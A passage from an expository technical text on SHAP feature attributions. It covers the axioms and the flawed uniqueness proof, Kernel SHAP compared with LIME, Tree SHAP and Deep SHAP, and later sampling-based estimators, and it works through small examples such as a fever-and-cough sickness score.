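where $x'$ is $x$ in simplified form. This is Shapley's efficiency condition applied to models. The base value has to be $f_x(\emptyset)$, the output with nothing present. If it could be anything, one could set it to $f(x)$ and give every feature zero, which would satisfy all three properties and explain nothing. LIME often lacks local accuracy, as in the two-word text where its numbers added up to 1¼ and the model's output was 1.

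Missingness requires that $\phi_i=0$ whenever $x'_i=0$, which applies to features that the original input lacked, such as a medical test that nobody ran. When every feature is present, it adds no constraint. It is easily confused with nullity, which applies to a feature that is present but never changes the output. All six methods satisfy missingness.

Consistency compares two models, $f$ and $f'$. If feature $i$ adds at least as much in $f'$ as in $f$, whichever other features are present, then its attribution must be at least as large in $f'$. In symbols, let $\Delta_i(S)$ be the change in the output of $f$ when feature $i$ joins a coalition $S$, and let $\Delta'_i(S)$ be the same change for $f'$. If

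$$\Delta'_i(S)\;\ge\;\Delta_i(S)\quad\text{for every } S \text{ without } i,$$

then $\phi_i(f',x)\ge\phi_i(f,x)$. This is Young's monotonicity under another name.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show how a method can fail here. Tree A gives a risk score of 80 to people with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. Tree B is the same except that it adds 10 for anyone with a cough. Each of the four combinations of symptoms is equally common, so the average score is 20 in tree A and 25 in tree B. An existing technique for trees, the Saabas method, follows a patient down the tree and credits each change in the average score to the feature at that split. Tree A splits on fever first and tree B on cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the results are:

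| | Tree A (score 80) | Tree B (score 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Saabas method | fever 20, cough 40 | fever 40, cough 25 |
| Shapley values | fever 30, cough 30 | fever 30, cough 35 |

Cough matters more in tree B, but its Saabas number falls from 40 to 25. Anyone comparing the two models by these numbers would wrongly conclude that cough matters less in tree B.

### Theorem 1 and the sickness score

According to Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 1, only one additive explanation model has all three properties. Its attributions are the Shapley values of the game whose characteristic function is $f_x$.

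The formula printed with the theorem has the wrong weights. When every feature is present, one of its terms requires the factorial of −1. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, found a case with a missing feature where the printed formula gives attributions that add up to 1 instead of 2. Lundberg and Lee listed the error in an errata document. The misprint doesn't affect the theorem, because the Shapley formula they meant is clear.

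One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. A sickness score is 2 for a person with both fever and cough, 5 for a person with only one of them, and 0 for a person with neither. To explain the score of 2, one adds the symptoms in both possible orders:

| Order | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 | −3 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | 5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Each symptom gets 1, and with a base value of 0 the explanation adds up to 2.

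### Why the theorem needs symmetry

Young's theorem relies on symmetry as well as efficiency and monotonicity. Lundberg and Lee included all three in their 2016 precursor, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. In 2017 they dropped symmetry because they thought consistency implied it.

The sickness score refutes this. Suppose a method always adds fever before cough, whatever the model. It gives fever 5 and cough −3, which add up to 2, so it is locally accurate, and if it skips absent features it satisfies missingness. It is also consistent. Fever always gets $f_x(\{\text{fever}\})-f_x(\emptyset)$, which is one of the differences that the consistency condition compares, so if none of fever's differences is smaller in another model, its attribution cannot be smaller either. The same reasoning works for cough. The method therefore has all three properties, yet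 its attributions differ from the Shapley values. It lacks only symmetry, since two symptoms with identical effects can get different numbers.

Van Batenburg proves this for a fixed order of any number of features. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a commentary whose author discussed the problem with Lundberg, goes further and shows that any weighted average over orders will do:

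$$\phi_i=\sum_{r}w(r)\,\bigl[f_x(B_i^r\cup\{i\})-f_x(B_i^r)\bigr]$$

Here $B_i^r$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in order $r$, and the weights $w(r)$ are any non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The Shapley value is the case where all the weights are equal. Both works find the mistake at the same step of Lundberg and Lee's supplementary proof, near its equation 9. The proof swaps two features and relies on their attributions swapping as well, which is not guaranteed without symmetry.

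Not every method with the three properties is a weighted average over orders. The commentary leaves this question open, but a counterexample settles it. For every model and every patient with both symptoms, the method adds 10 to fever's Shapley value and subtracts 10 from cough's. The total is unchanged, and consistency still holds because the adjustment is the same for every model. The explanation of the sickness score becomes 11 for fever and −9 for cough, and a model that ignored both symptoms would get 10 and −10. The three properties therefore allow a method to credit a feature that the model never uses. Adding nullity would rule out this method, but not those that use a fixed order.

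The Saabas method is inconsistent because the order in which it takes features changes with the tree. Lundberg and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to its use of a single order, but as in the fixed-order example, a single order causes no inconsistency if it stays the same. If the method always took fever first, cough would get 40 in tree A and 45 in tree B, as it should.

If symmetry is added back for all features, no method can satisfy it together with missingness and local accuracy. Suppose feature 1 is present in the input and feature 2 is missing, the output is 1 with either feature alone and 2 with both, and the base value is 0. By missingness, feature 2 gets zero, and by symmetry, feature 1 must get zero as well, but local accuracy requires the attributions to add up to the output of 1. Van Batenburg therefore applies symmetry and consistency only to the features present in the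 input. With that restriction, the Shapley values are the only attributions that also satisfy local accuracy and missingness.

Adding symmetry as a requirement changes no published SHAP values, and few people would object to it. Later accounts often include it. Lee's (2022) course slides and the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* both list symmetry as a fairness axiom. But Lundberg (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Science and Medicine*, still wrote that the uniqueness results apply to the entire class.

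The error weakens the case against rival methods. Lundberg and Lee concluded that any method in the class that departs from the Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. DeepLIFT is locally accurate, so by that reasoning it must violate consistency. The corrected theorem implies only that it violates consistency or symmetry.

Symmetry may also be undesirable in some situations. In the commentary's example, a doctor examines an injured arm and then orders an X-ray. The doctor learns a lot from the examination when it comes first, as it nearly always does, but almost nothing from it after seeing the X-ray. Averaging over both orders can make the examination look less useful than it is in practice. In another of the commentary's examples, which uses invented numbers, an analyst puts a health worker's chance of having COVID-19 at 10% before any tests, and at 98% after learning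 that the worker has no dry cough, has a fever and has a positive swab. The Shapley value of the fever is about 7 percentage points, but the fever contributes 10 when the checks follow their usual order of cough, fever and swab. Frye and colleagues argued in 2019 that the weights on the orders should reflect known causes.

Equal weights seem the better default for someone debugging a model, because the model receives all its inputs together and there is no reason to favor one order over another. The argument for unequal weights is strongest when the user wants to know which tests are worth doing, which depends as much on the testing process as on the model.

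### What SHAP values are

Even with symmetry, the theorem gives a unique answer only once someone has chosen $f_x$, the output for each coalition. Lundberg and Lee chose the model's expected output given the features in the coalition:

$$f_x(S)=E[\,f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\,]$$

SHAP values are the Shapley values of this game. The base value is the average prediction, and each SHAP value is the average change in the expected prediction when its feature becomes known.

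By this definition, the symptoms in the sickness example do not have SHAP values of 1, because that calculation compared the patient with somebody who has neither symptom. Suppose that half of all patients have a fever and, independently, half have a cough. The average score is then 3 overall, 3.5 among patients with a fever, 3.5 among patients with a cough, and 2 among those with both. For a patient with both symptoms, fever raises the expected score by 0.5 if it is added first and lowers it by 1.5 if it is added second. Its SHAP value is the average of these changes, −½, and cough has the same value. Fever therefore gets +1 when the patient is compared with a healthy person and −½ when the same patient is compared with the average patient. Both values are correct, but a reader needs to know which comparison was used to interpret them.

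The conditional expectation is hard to compute, because the data may contain few or no cases that match the known features exactly. Lundberg and Lee therefore described two successive approximations:

$$E[\,f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\,]\;\approx\;E[\,f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,]\;\approx\;f\bigl(x_S,E[X_{\bar S}]\bigr)$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of missing features. The approximation in the middle assumes that the missing features are independent of the known ones, so that one can draw their values from the whole population. This goes wrong when symptoms occur together. If 90% of patients with a fever also have a cough, their expected score is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3. Drawing coughs from the whole population, where half the patients have one, gives 3.5.

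The last expression also assumes that the model is linear. It requires running the model only once, with each missing feature set to its average. This doesn't change the result for a linear model, but for the sickness score it means scoring a patient with half a cough, which the scoring rule does not cover.

Lundberg and Lee used these approximations to relate the older methods. Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence assume independence. DeepLIFT assumes both independence and linearity if its reference input is the average input. Layer-wise relevance propagation makes the same assumptions but uses a reference of zero, which is less likely to be typical, so *An unexpected unity* describes DeepLIFT as the better approximation. Lundberg and Lee also grouped LIME with DeepLIFT. This grouping fits LIME's treatment of images, where it covers a missing patch with a fixed filler,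 but not its treatment of tables, where its software draws random values.

SHAP's definition does not quite fit the framework, which maps each simplified input to one full input that the model can run on. SHAP uses a conditional expectation, which averages the model's output over many inputs. The theorem still holds, because it requires only a number for each coalition. The choice between the exact expectation and the version that assumes independent features is more serious, and it became the main dispute about SHAP after 2019.

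### What the properties leave open

The framework gave people a reason to prefer one setting of a method over another. LIME's kernel and DeepLIFT's rules for dividing credit had been chosen by judgement, and Lundberg and Lee could derive replacements for both from the Shapley value. DeepLIFT's developers had used early versions of the work to justify improvements to their method by the time Lundberg and Lee submitted the 2017 paper.

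The reviewers were less sure that SHAP values are better explanations. One of them called the claim "contentious" and thought that Lundberg and Lee had picked examples that favoured SHAP. The reviewer's counterexample was a filter in an image network that gives a positive output when the image matches some pattern closely enough and zero otherwise. When the output is zero, a person might say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP can give positive numbers to the pixels that fit the pattern and negative numbers to the rest. For example, if there are two pixels, each independently on in half of all images, and the filter outputs 1 only when both are on, then the base value is ¼. For an image with just the first pixel on, the output is 0 and the SHAP values are ⅛ and −⅜. These values are a reasonable explanation of why the output is below average, but a strange account of what the filter detected.

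Another reviewer found local accuracy too restrictive and pointed out that SHAP does not always return a simple model unchanged. Even when a model is a weighted sum of features that are either 0 or 1, its SHAP values can differ from its coefficients, because SHAP measures contributions relative to the average prediction. For example, a feature with a coefficient of 10 that is present in half of the data gets a value of 5 when it is present and −5 when it is absent.

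Consistency also implies that two models with the same output for every coalition must get the same attributions, even if they behave differently at intermediate feature values. Integrated Gradients, another method for neural networks, can give such models different attributions. It moves in a straight line from a reference input to the actual input and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way. Suppose the models are $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2^2$, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). If absent features are set to 0, both models output 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley values are ½ and ½ for each model. Integrated Gradients also gives ½ and ½ for $x_1x_2$, but it gives ⅓ and ⅔ for $x_1x_2^2$ because the output responds more strongly to the second feature along the path. These attributions also add up to the output. Sarpong and Commey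 (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that which explanation is correct in such cases usually depends on which axioms one prefers.

None of the three properties addresses whether an explanation should be additive. The additive explanation of the sickness score is that fever adds 1 and cough adds 1. Anyone who read this as a description of the model would expect fever alone to score 1, but it scores 5. The total for both symptoms is right, but the explanation leaves out the most important fact about the model, which is that the two symptoms together count for less than either alone.

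Lundberg and colleagues responded to this problem in 2018 with SHAP interaction values, which give numbers to pairs of features as well. For two features $i$ and $j$, the effect of having both, beyond what each does separately, is the change that $i$ makes when $j$ is present minus the change it makes when $j$ is absent:

$$I_{ij}(S)=\Delta_i(S\cup\{j\})-\Delta_i(S)$$

Averaging this over the coalitions $S$ of the other features, with weights like Shapley's, gives the total interaction. Each feature gets half of it:

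$$\Phi_{ij}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{S}\frac{s!\,(M-2-s)!}{(M-1)!}\;I_{ij}(S)$$

where $s$ is the number of features in $S$.

A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus its interactions with other features. In the sickness example, measured from a person with no symptoms, fever adds −3 to the score if there is a cough and 5 if there is not, so the interaction is −3 − 5 = −8, or −4 for each symptom. Each symptom has a SHAP value of 1, so its main effect is 1 − (−4) = 5. Together, 5 for fever, 5 for cough and −8 for having both describe the score completely. The ordinary Shapley values combine each symptom's main effect with half of the −8.

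Including an effect for each pair of features makes the explanation longer. Ten features have 45 pairs, so the reader gets 55 numbers instead of ten, and effects that involve three or more features are still spread over the pairs. Statisticians call the complete version the functional ANOVA decomposition. It writes a function as a constant plus an effect for every feature, every pair, every triple and so on, up to $2^p$ terms for $p$ features. Herren and Hahn (2022) connect SHAP to this decomposition in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* and trace most of the difficulty of approximating SHAP to the number of terms estimated and the choice of a distribution for the features.

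A single number per feature is a reasonable summary when the interactions between features are small, but the SHAP values alone do not show whether they are. For a patient with both symptoms, a model that adds 1 for each symptom gets the same explanation as the sickness score does.

### Other ways to unify the methods

In *Explaining by Removing* (2021), Covert, Lundberg and Lee proposed a broader framework. It compares 26 methods by how they remove features, which aspect of the model they explain, and how they summarise each feature's effect. For example, a method can explain the model's error instead of its prediction, or summarise by removing one feature at a time. The Shapley value is one of several possible summaries, and explanations need not be additive. The framework does not cover methods that only pass numbers back through a network, such as DeepLIFT, because they do not remove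 features, although they were among the original six.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) started from LIME's idea instead. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* showed that eight methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and several based on gradients, all fit a simple model to the complex one near the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the fit's error. This result partly answered a reviewer who had asked Lundberg and Lee in 2017 whether their theory could cover gradient methods. Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation can be the best fit in every neighbourhood. They suggested choosing a method that recovers the original model when that model is already simple, which is similar to the check the 2017 reviewer had proposed.

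The practical advice is therefore quite different. Lundberg and Lee's theorem, with symmetry restored, gives one rule for everyone who accepts its conditions, while for Han and colleagues the best method depends on which changes to the input the user cares about. The two positions are compatible, because a user who accepts Shapley's conditions still has to decide what an absent feature means, and that decision determines which altered inputs the model is run on.

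Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on such assumptions. They group the choices into five kinds: the characteristic function, the reference input, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit through a network. They also propose a ten-item checklist to help researchers report these choices. For the sickness score, researchers would have to report whether they compare the patient with a healthy person or with the average patient, since that determines whether a fever counts as +1 or −½.

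## Computing SHAP values: Kernel SHAP, its contrast with LIME, and faster methods

The 2017 framework defined SHAP values but did not make them faster to compute, because a model with $M$ features still has $2^M$ coalitions. To reduce the computation, Lundberg and Lee adapted LIME's weighted regression. They proved that it returns Shapley values if one changes the weights on the altered copies and drops the penalty for complexity. Their method, Kernel SHAP, works on any model but is slow, and much of the later research has tried to speed it up or replace it for particular kinds of model.

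### LIME's regression with new weights

Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 2 sets LIME's penalty $\Omega(g)$ to zero, keeps the squared loss, and gives each altered copy $z'$ the weight

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features present and $\binom{M}{|z'|}$ is the number of coalitions of that size. This is the Shapley kernel. When no features or all features are present, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the fit has to be exact at those two points. That fixes the base value at the output with nothing known and makes the attributions add up to the prediction. In practice, the software builds these two requirements into the regression as constraints.

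With ten features, a coalition of one has a weight of 9/(10 × 1 × 9) = 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of 9/(252 × 25), or about 0.0014. The table compares these with LIME's weights for a ten-word text, using cosine distance and a kernel width of 0.25:

| Features present | Shapley kernel | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | infinite | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 0.0036 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.25 |
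| 3 | 0.0036 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0006 |
| 0 | infinite | almost 0 |

LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the original input, but the Shapley kernel is symmetric. With ten features, a copy with one feature left has the same weight as a copy with one feature missing, and 70 times the weight of a copy with half its features left. A text with a single word left gets this much weight because the Shapley value averages over all orders in which features can join, and each of the ten features joins first in a tenth of them.

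To see why these weights work, compare two features, $i$ and $j$. If the weights depend only on coalition size and the attributions have a fixed total, least squares sets the gap between $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ to a weighted average of $f_x(T\cup\{i\})-f_x(T\cup\{j\})$, over all coalitions $T$ that contain neither feature. In other words, it measures how much the output changes when one feature takes the other's place. Shapley's formula gives the same kind of average, with every size of $T$ counting equally:

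$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{t=0}^{M-2}\;\operatorname*{average}_{|T|=t}\bigl[f_x(T\cup\{i\})-f_x(T\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

There are $\binom{M-2}{t}$ coalitions $T$ of size $t$, so each needs a weight proportional to $1/\binom{M-2}{t}$ for all sizes to count equally. This weight is the Shapley kernel, up to a constant factor. If the total of the attributions and all the differences between them are correct, then every attribution is correct.

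This argument does not rely on the faulty uniqueness proof behind Theorem 1. While preparing their paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent formulation of the result in econometrics in 1988.

Kernel SHAP saves time by fitting the regression to a sample of coalitions:

1. Run the model on the input, and average its output over the background data, a sample of inputs that supplies values for missing features. These two numbers are the prediction and the base value.
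2. Draw coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel.
3. For each coalition, keep its features at their actual values, fill in the others from each background row in turn, and average the model's outputs.
4. Fit the additive explanation model to these averages by least squares, under the two constraints.

With 100 background rows, each coalition requires 100 runs of the model. According to *RelShap* (2026), the code draws coalitions at random only when there are too many to try them all, and if the same coalition comes up twice, it increases that coalition's weight instead of adding it to the regression again. Every coalition helps estimate every feature's attribution, whereas Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method needs separate samples for each feature.

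Step 3 fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, a method called marginal removal. Sarpong and Commey point out that Kernel SHAP therefore assumes that features are independent. Drawing more coalitions does not correct for this.

### The sickness score, fitted both ways

The sickness score is 2 with both symptoms, 5 with only one and 0 with neither, so Kernel SHAP has four points to fit when explaining a score of 2. The points with both symptoms and with neither have infinite weight, so the base value must be 0 and the two attributions must add up to 2. The other two points have a weight of ½ each. Since the two symptoms have identical effects, each gets +1.

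A LIME-style fit has finite weights that fall with distance from the patient. If the weights are 1 for both symptoms, 0.5 for either alone and 0.1 for neither, weighted least squares gives a constant term of 5.33 and a coefficient of −1.4 for each symptom.

| Symptoms present | Actual score | Kernel SHAP's fit | LIME-style fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2.53 |
| One | 5 | 1 | 3.93 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 5.33 |

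The two explanations give opposite signs, but neither is wrong. LIME's negative numbers describe how each symptom lowers the score near this patient. If the cough cleared up, for example, the score would rise from 2 to 5. Kernel SHAP explains the increase from the base value of 0 to the score of 2, averaging each symptom's contribution over both orders of adding the symptoms. A doctor who read its +1 as the effect of curing the cough would wrongly expect the score to fall to 1. LIME's −1.4 would mislead someone who wanted to know why the patient scores higher than a healthy person.

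As with the two-word text, LIME's result depends on the kernel. If the kernel gave the healthy person zero weight, each symptom would get −3, which is the change in score from adding it to the other symptom. With equal weights on all four points, each symptom would get +1, as in Kernel SHAP, but the predicted score would be 4.

### The 2017 experiments

Lundberg and Lee tested Kernel SHAP's efficiency on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. For one input to each tree, they tracked the estimate for a single feature as the number of model runs increased, repeating the process 200 times at each sample size. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs than Shapley sampling to reach similar accuracy. LIME's estimates could differ considerably from the SHAP values. Their version of Kernel SHAP included a form of Lasso, which favours explanations with few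 features and so probably suited the second tree. Two inputs are weak evidence for a general claim about efficiency, but later studies with many more inputs supported the claim.

They also asked workers on Mechanical Turk to explain simple models. Thirty people divided the sickness score of 2 between fever and cough. Another 52 read a story about three men whose profit depended on the best quiz score among them. The men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they earned $5. If the first man joins before the second, he adds $5 and the second adds nothing. In the opposite order, the second adds $4 and the first adds $1. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of $3 for the first man and $2 for the second. The third man's value is $0 because he never adds anything. In both studies, the most common human answer agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or the original DeepLIFT.

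Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match those given by people who understand the model, but they asked people to share out credit, which is the problem the Shapley value was designed to solve. One task, dividing money among three men, is close to Shapley's own setting. If they had asked how the score would change without the fever, people who understood the rule would have said that it would rise, and LIME's negative numbers would have looked better. The studies are therefore good evidence that Shapley values match common ideas about sharing credit, at least for games with two or three players. They are weak evidence that SHAP explains models better than LIME, because a user who wants to debug a model or change its output may not be asking about credit.

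The last experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a neural network trained to recognise them. Lundberg and Lee used each method to choose 20% of an image's pixels to erase, with the aim of making the network classify an 8 as a 3. They measured the change in the log odds of the two digits over 20 random images. Methods closer to SHAP values did better, including a version of DeepLIFT that its developers had revised to approximate Shapley values more closely. The comparison was slightly uneven, because both versions of DeepLIFT explained the network's last linear layer while SHAP and LIME explained its final output. Kernel SHAP took 50,000 samples to explain each small black-and-white digit, which shows how much computation it can require.

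### Linear models and neural networks

Knowing the type of model often makes sampling unnecessary. For a linear model $f(x)=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$ with marginal removal, the SHAP values are the contributions $w_i\,(x_i-E[x_i])$ that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already derived. Lundberg and Lee named this Linear SHAP. Their corollary gives the base value as the intercept, $b$, but it has to be the mean prediction, $b+\sum_i w_i E[x_i]$. For example, suppose a credit score is 20 points plus 3 for each year in the same job, and an applicant has been in theirs for 4 years, while the average is 10. The applicant's score is 32, the mean score is 50, and the SHAP value is 3 × (4 − 10) = −18. Adding −18 to the mean score gives the correct 32, but adding it to the intercept gives 2. The two base values are equal only when the terms $w_i E[x_i]$ sum to zero, for instance when every feature averages zero.

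Deep SHAP, also from the 2017 paper, adapts DeepLIFT to approximate SHAP values for neural networks. It treats a large network as a chain of simple parts whose SHAP values are easy to compute. It divides each value by the difference between the part's input and its reference value to get a multiplier. It then works backwards from the output, multiplying these multipliers along each path and adding up the paths, much as the chain rule combines derivatives.

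Suppose a tiny network adds two inputs and outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. Inputs of 2 and 1 give a sum of 3 and an output of 2, while reference inputs of 0 give a sum and output of 0. The threshold step turns a difference of 3 into a difference of 2, so its multiplier is ⅔. The addition step has a multiplier of 1 for each input. Deep SHAP therefore attributes 2 × ⅔ ≈ 1.33 to the first input and 1 × ⅔ ≈ 0.67 to the second. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because the first input alone produces an output of 1 and the second alone produces 0. Both explanations add up to 2, but Deep SHAP treats the threshold as a straight line and so misses part of the interaction between the inputs.

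Chen and colleagues therefore class Deep SHAP as biased, meaning that its error does not shrink with more computation. Its advantage is speed, since its running time is roughly proportional to the size of the network times the number of reference inputs. Max pooling, where a network passes on only the largest of several values, was a weak point of the original DeepLIFT. Lundberg and Lee worked out an exact method for it, Max SHAP, which sorts the $M$ inputs and takes time proportional to $M^2$ instead of $M2^M$.

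Other researchers have given up speed or flexibility to get more accurate explanations. Chen and colleagues describe DASP, which tracks the average and spread of the signals inside the network for coalitions of each size. It is less biased than DeepLIFT but can need as many model runs as the square of the number of features. ShapNets restrict the network so that each internal unit has only a few inputs, typically two to four, which makes the exact formula practical to compute for each unit. Shallow ShapNets give exact explanations but predict less accurately than ordinary deep networks.

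### Tree SHAP

SHAP values are easiest to compute for decision trees, because a tree has a limited number of leaves and only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether an input reaches it. Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced Tree SHAP in 2018, and a second version followed in 2020.

The 2018 version, now known as path-dependent Tree SHAP, starts at the top of the tree. It follows the branch that matches the input when a split uses a known feature. When the feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that took each one. In the earlier example of tree A, where only people with both fever and cough get a risk score of 80, knowing just one symptom gives an expected score of 40, because half the examples have the other symptom. Tree SHAP follows all coalitions down the tree together instead of repeating the walk for each one, and tracks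 what proportion of the coalitions of each size reach each branch. According to Chen and colleagues, the running time is proportional to $LH^2$, where $L$ is the number of leaves and $H$ the depth. That is about 800 units of work for a tree with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, regardless of how many features the data set has.

The 2020 version, interventional Tree SHAP, is exact for marginal removal. It compares the input with one background row at a time. For each leaf, let $a$ be the number of features on the path that only the input's values satisfy, and $b$ the number that only the background row's values satisfy. A hybrid of the two reaches the leaf if it takes the $a$ features from the input and the $b$ features from the background row. The leaf's score is shared out by counting the orders in which switching a feature to the input's value completes or breaks this combination. Each of the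 $a$ features gets $(a-1)!\,b!/(a+b)!$ of the score, and each of the $b$ features gets $-a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$. If neither the input nor the background row satisfies a condition on the path, no hybrid reaches the leaf.

Tree A is easy to check. For a patient with both symptoms, the only leaf that matters is the one worth 80:

| Background row | Fever's share | Cough's share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 40 | 40 |
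| Fever only | 0 | 80 |
| Cough only | 80 | 0 |
| Both symptoms | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 30 | 30 |

Tree SHAP explains a forest or another sum of trees by explaining each tree separately and adding the results, which Shapley's linearity condition allows. Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the trees and the number of background rows. Chen and colleagues call the method "fairly remarkable" because it is exact and gives the same answer every time, even for complicated models. Partly for this reason, people often use SHAP with gradient-boosted trees, and researchers use Tree SHAP to check the accuracy of other methods.

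The path-dependent version is less well founded. It is meant to use conditional removal, where the missing values must be consistent with the known ones, but it estimates how the data are distributed from the tree's own splits, which generally give only a rough approximation.

### Better sampling for Kernel SHAP

The original Kernel SHAP gave users no way to know how many coalitions they needed or how uncertain the results were. Covert and Lee (2020) set out to fix both problems in *Improving KernelSHAP*. In 250 runs on one prediction from a census model, they found that nearly all of the error came from random variation between runs rather than bias. They also designed a provably unbiased version, but its results varied so much more that it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy.

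Their most useful idea was paired sampling, which uses each sampled coalition together with its complement, all the features the coalition leaves out. On four data sets, with 100 predictions from each, this reduced the number of samples needed by factors of 12.7, 7.4, 13.7 and 2.5, or about nine on average.

Why it worked so well was unclear for several years. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, proved that paired Kernel SHAP gives exactly the same estimates as a larger regression with an extra term for every pair of features. The algebra behind this is short. Since the attributions have a fixed total, the additive model predicts the same sum for any coalition and its complement, so only the difference between the two outputs affects the fit. An interaction between features $i$ and $j$ contributes $z_iz_j$ to one output and $(1-z_i)(1-z_j)$ to the other, and

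$$z_iz_j-(1-z_i)(1-z_j)=z_i+z_j-1$$

The product disappears and leaves equal effects for the two features, which is how Shapley's rule divides an interaction between two players. With 14 features, pairing thus accounts for the 91 pairwise interactions without estimating any of them. Mayer and Wüthrich had shown a special case in *Shapley Values* (2025), that paired sampling recovers the exact values if a model has no interactions among three or more features.

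To decide when to stop sampling, Covert and Lee estimate how much each attribution would vary between runs. They stop when the largest standard deviation is less than a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving that fraction takes about four times as many samples. The same relationship can be used to forecast the running time early on. Chen and colleagues warn that features with similar attributions could still swap ranks if sampling continued past this point, and suggest stopping only when more samples are very unlikely to change the ranking.

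*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) changed which coalitions to draw. Kernel SHAP draws them in proportion to their weights in the regression, a plausible choice without a firm justification. A data point's leverage score is a better measure of how much it matters to a regression, and Musco and Witter showed that sampling by leverage score here amounts to drawing every coalition size equally often. With ten features, coalitions with just one feature present or just one missing then make up 22% of the samples, compared with 39% in Kernel SHAP. The regression still uses the Shapley kernel, with a correction for the different sampling.

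Their method, Leverage SHAP, had about half the error of the SHAP package's optimised Kernel SHAP on average over eight data sets. On crime data from US communities, with ten model evaluations per feature, its median error was 0.009, compared with 0.016 for the package and 0.088 for Kernel SHAP without pairing or other improvements. These are squared errors relative to the squared size of the true attributions. Leverage SHAP also has an accuracy guarantee that requires roughly $n\log n$ model evaluations for $n$ features. Later work proved guarantees for Kernel SHAP too. The guarantee for Leverage SHAP weakens when an additive model fits the coalitions' outputs poorly, and its accuracy also fell in such cases in the experiments. SHAP values are therefore harder to compute for models with strong interactions, which they also summarise less well.

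### Inputs with very many features

The best sampling method depends on the number of features. Chen and colleagues compared several methods on gradient-boosted trees, measuring error against Tree SHAP. Paired Kernel SHAP was the most efficient for data sets with 10 and 79 features. For one with 280 features, methods that estimate each feature separately did better, including Štrumbelj and Kononenko's adaptive sampling from 2013. Many features in a wide data set contribute almost nothing, and these methods soon stop sampling them. When Chen and colleagues added 100 useless features to the ten-feature data set, every method slowed down, but the methods that estimate each feature separately slowed down the least.

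FastSHAP is designed for users who need many explanations of the same model. It trains a neural network that takes an input and returns all of its attributions at once. Training doesn't require known SHAP values. Its objective is the Kernel SHAP regression, averaged over many inputs and coalitions, so a perfect network would return exact Shapley values. A real network returns approximations, which vary from one training run to another. If they don't add up to the prediction, FastSHAP divides the difference equally among the features. Chen and colleagues note that this correction never moves the attributions as a whole further from the true values. Training takes a lot of computation, but each explanation afterwards takes only a single pass through the network. Researchers have since used learned estimates of this kind for reinforcement learning agents.

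Several recent estimators replace Kernel SHAP's linear model with one that can represent interactions. They fit this model to a sample of coalitions, then quickly calculate its Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues' PolySHAP uses polynomials. They tested it on 15 prediction tasks with 8 to 101 features, explaining 30 inputs for each. Because paired sampling already accounts for interactions between two features, PolySHAP improved on paired Kernel SHAP only when it included interactions among three. The gains were clear for inputs with few features and modest for those with 60 or more. Fourteen features form 364 triples, but 101 features form 166,650, far more than the 20,000 model evaluations the tests allowed.

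Two rival methods use decision trees as the richer model. RegressionMSR, which adds a correction for the trees' errors, was the only method to match PolySHAP in Fumagalli and colleagues' tests. It did well on tabular data, which is unsurprising because the models being explained there were also made of trees, but it did badly on one artificial task. ProxySPEX is for large language models, where each evaluation takes a lot of computation. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, it beats Kernel SHAP with fewer than five evaluations per feature and performs about as well with more. That makes it most useful for long prompts, for which even a few evaluations per word may be too many.

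Another way to cope with large inputs is to define fewer features. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, studied six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each video frame and each word as one feature, rather than every pixel or fragment of a word. Some inputs still had 180 frames as well as the text, and the sampling method they used from the SHAP package was so slow that they could explain only 50 or 60 questions from each of four data sets. Individual frames typically had much smaller attributions than individual words. Grouping pixels into frames makes this kind of study possible, but it cannot show which part of a frame the model used.

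### How hard exact computation is

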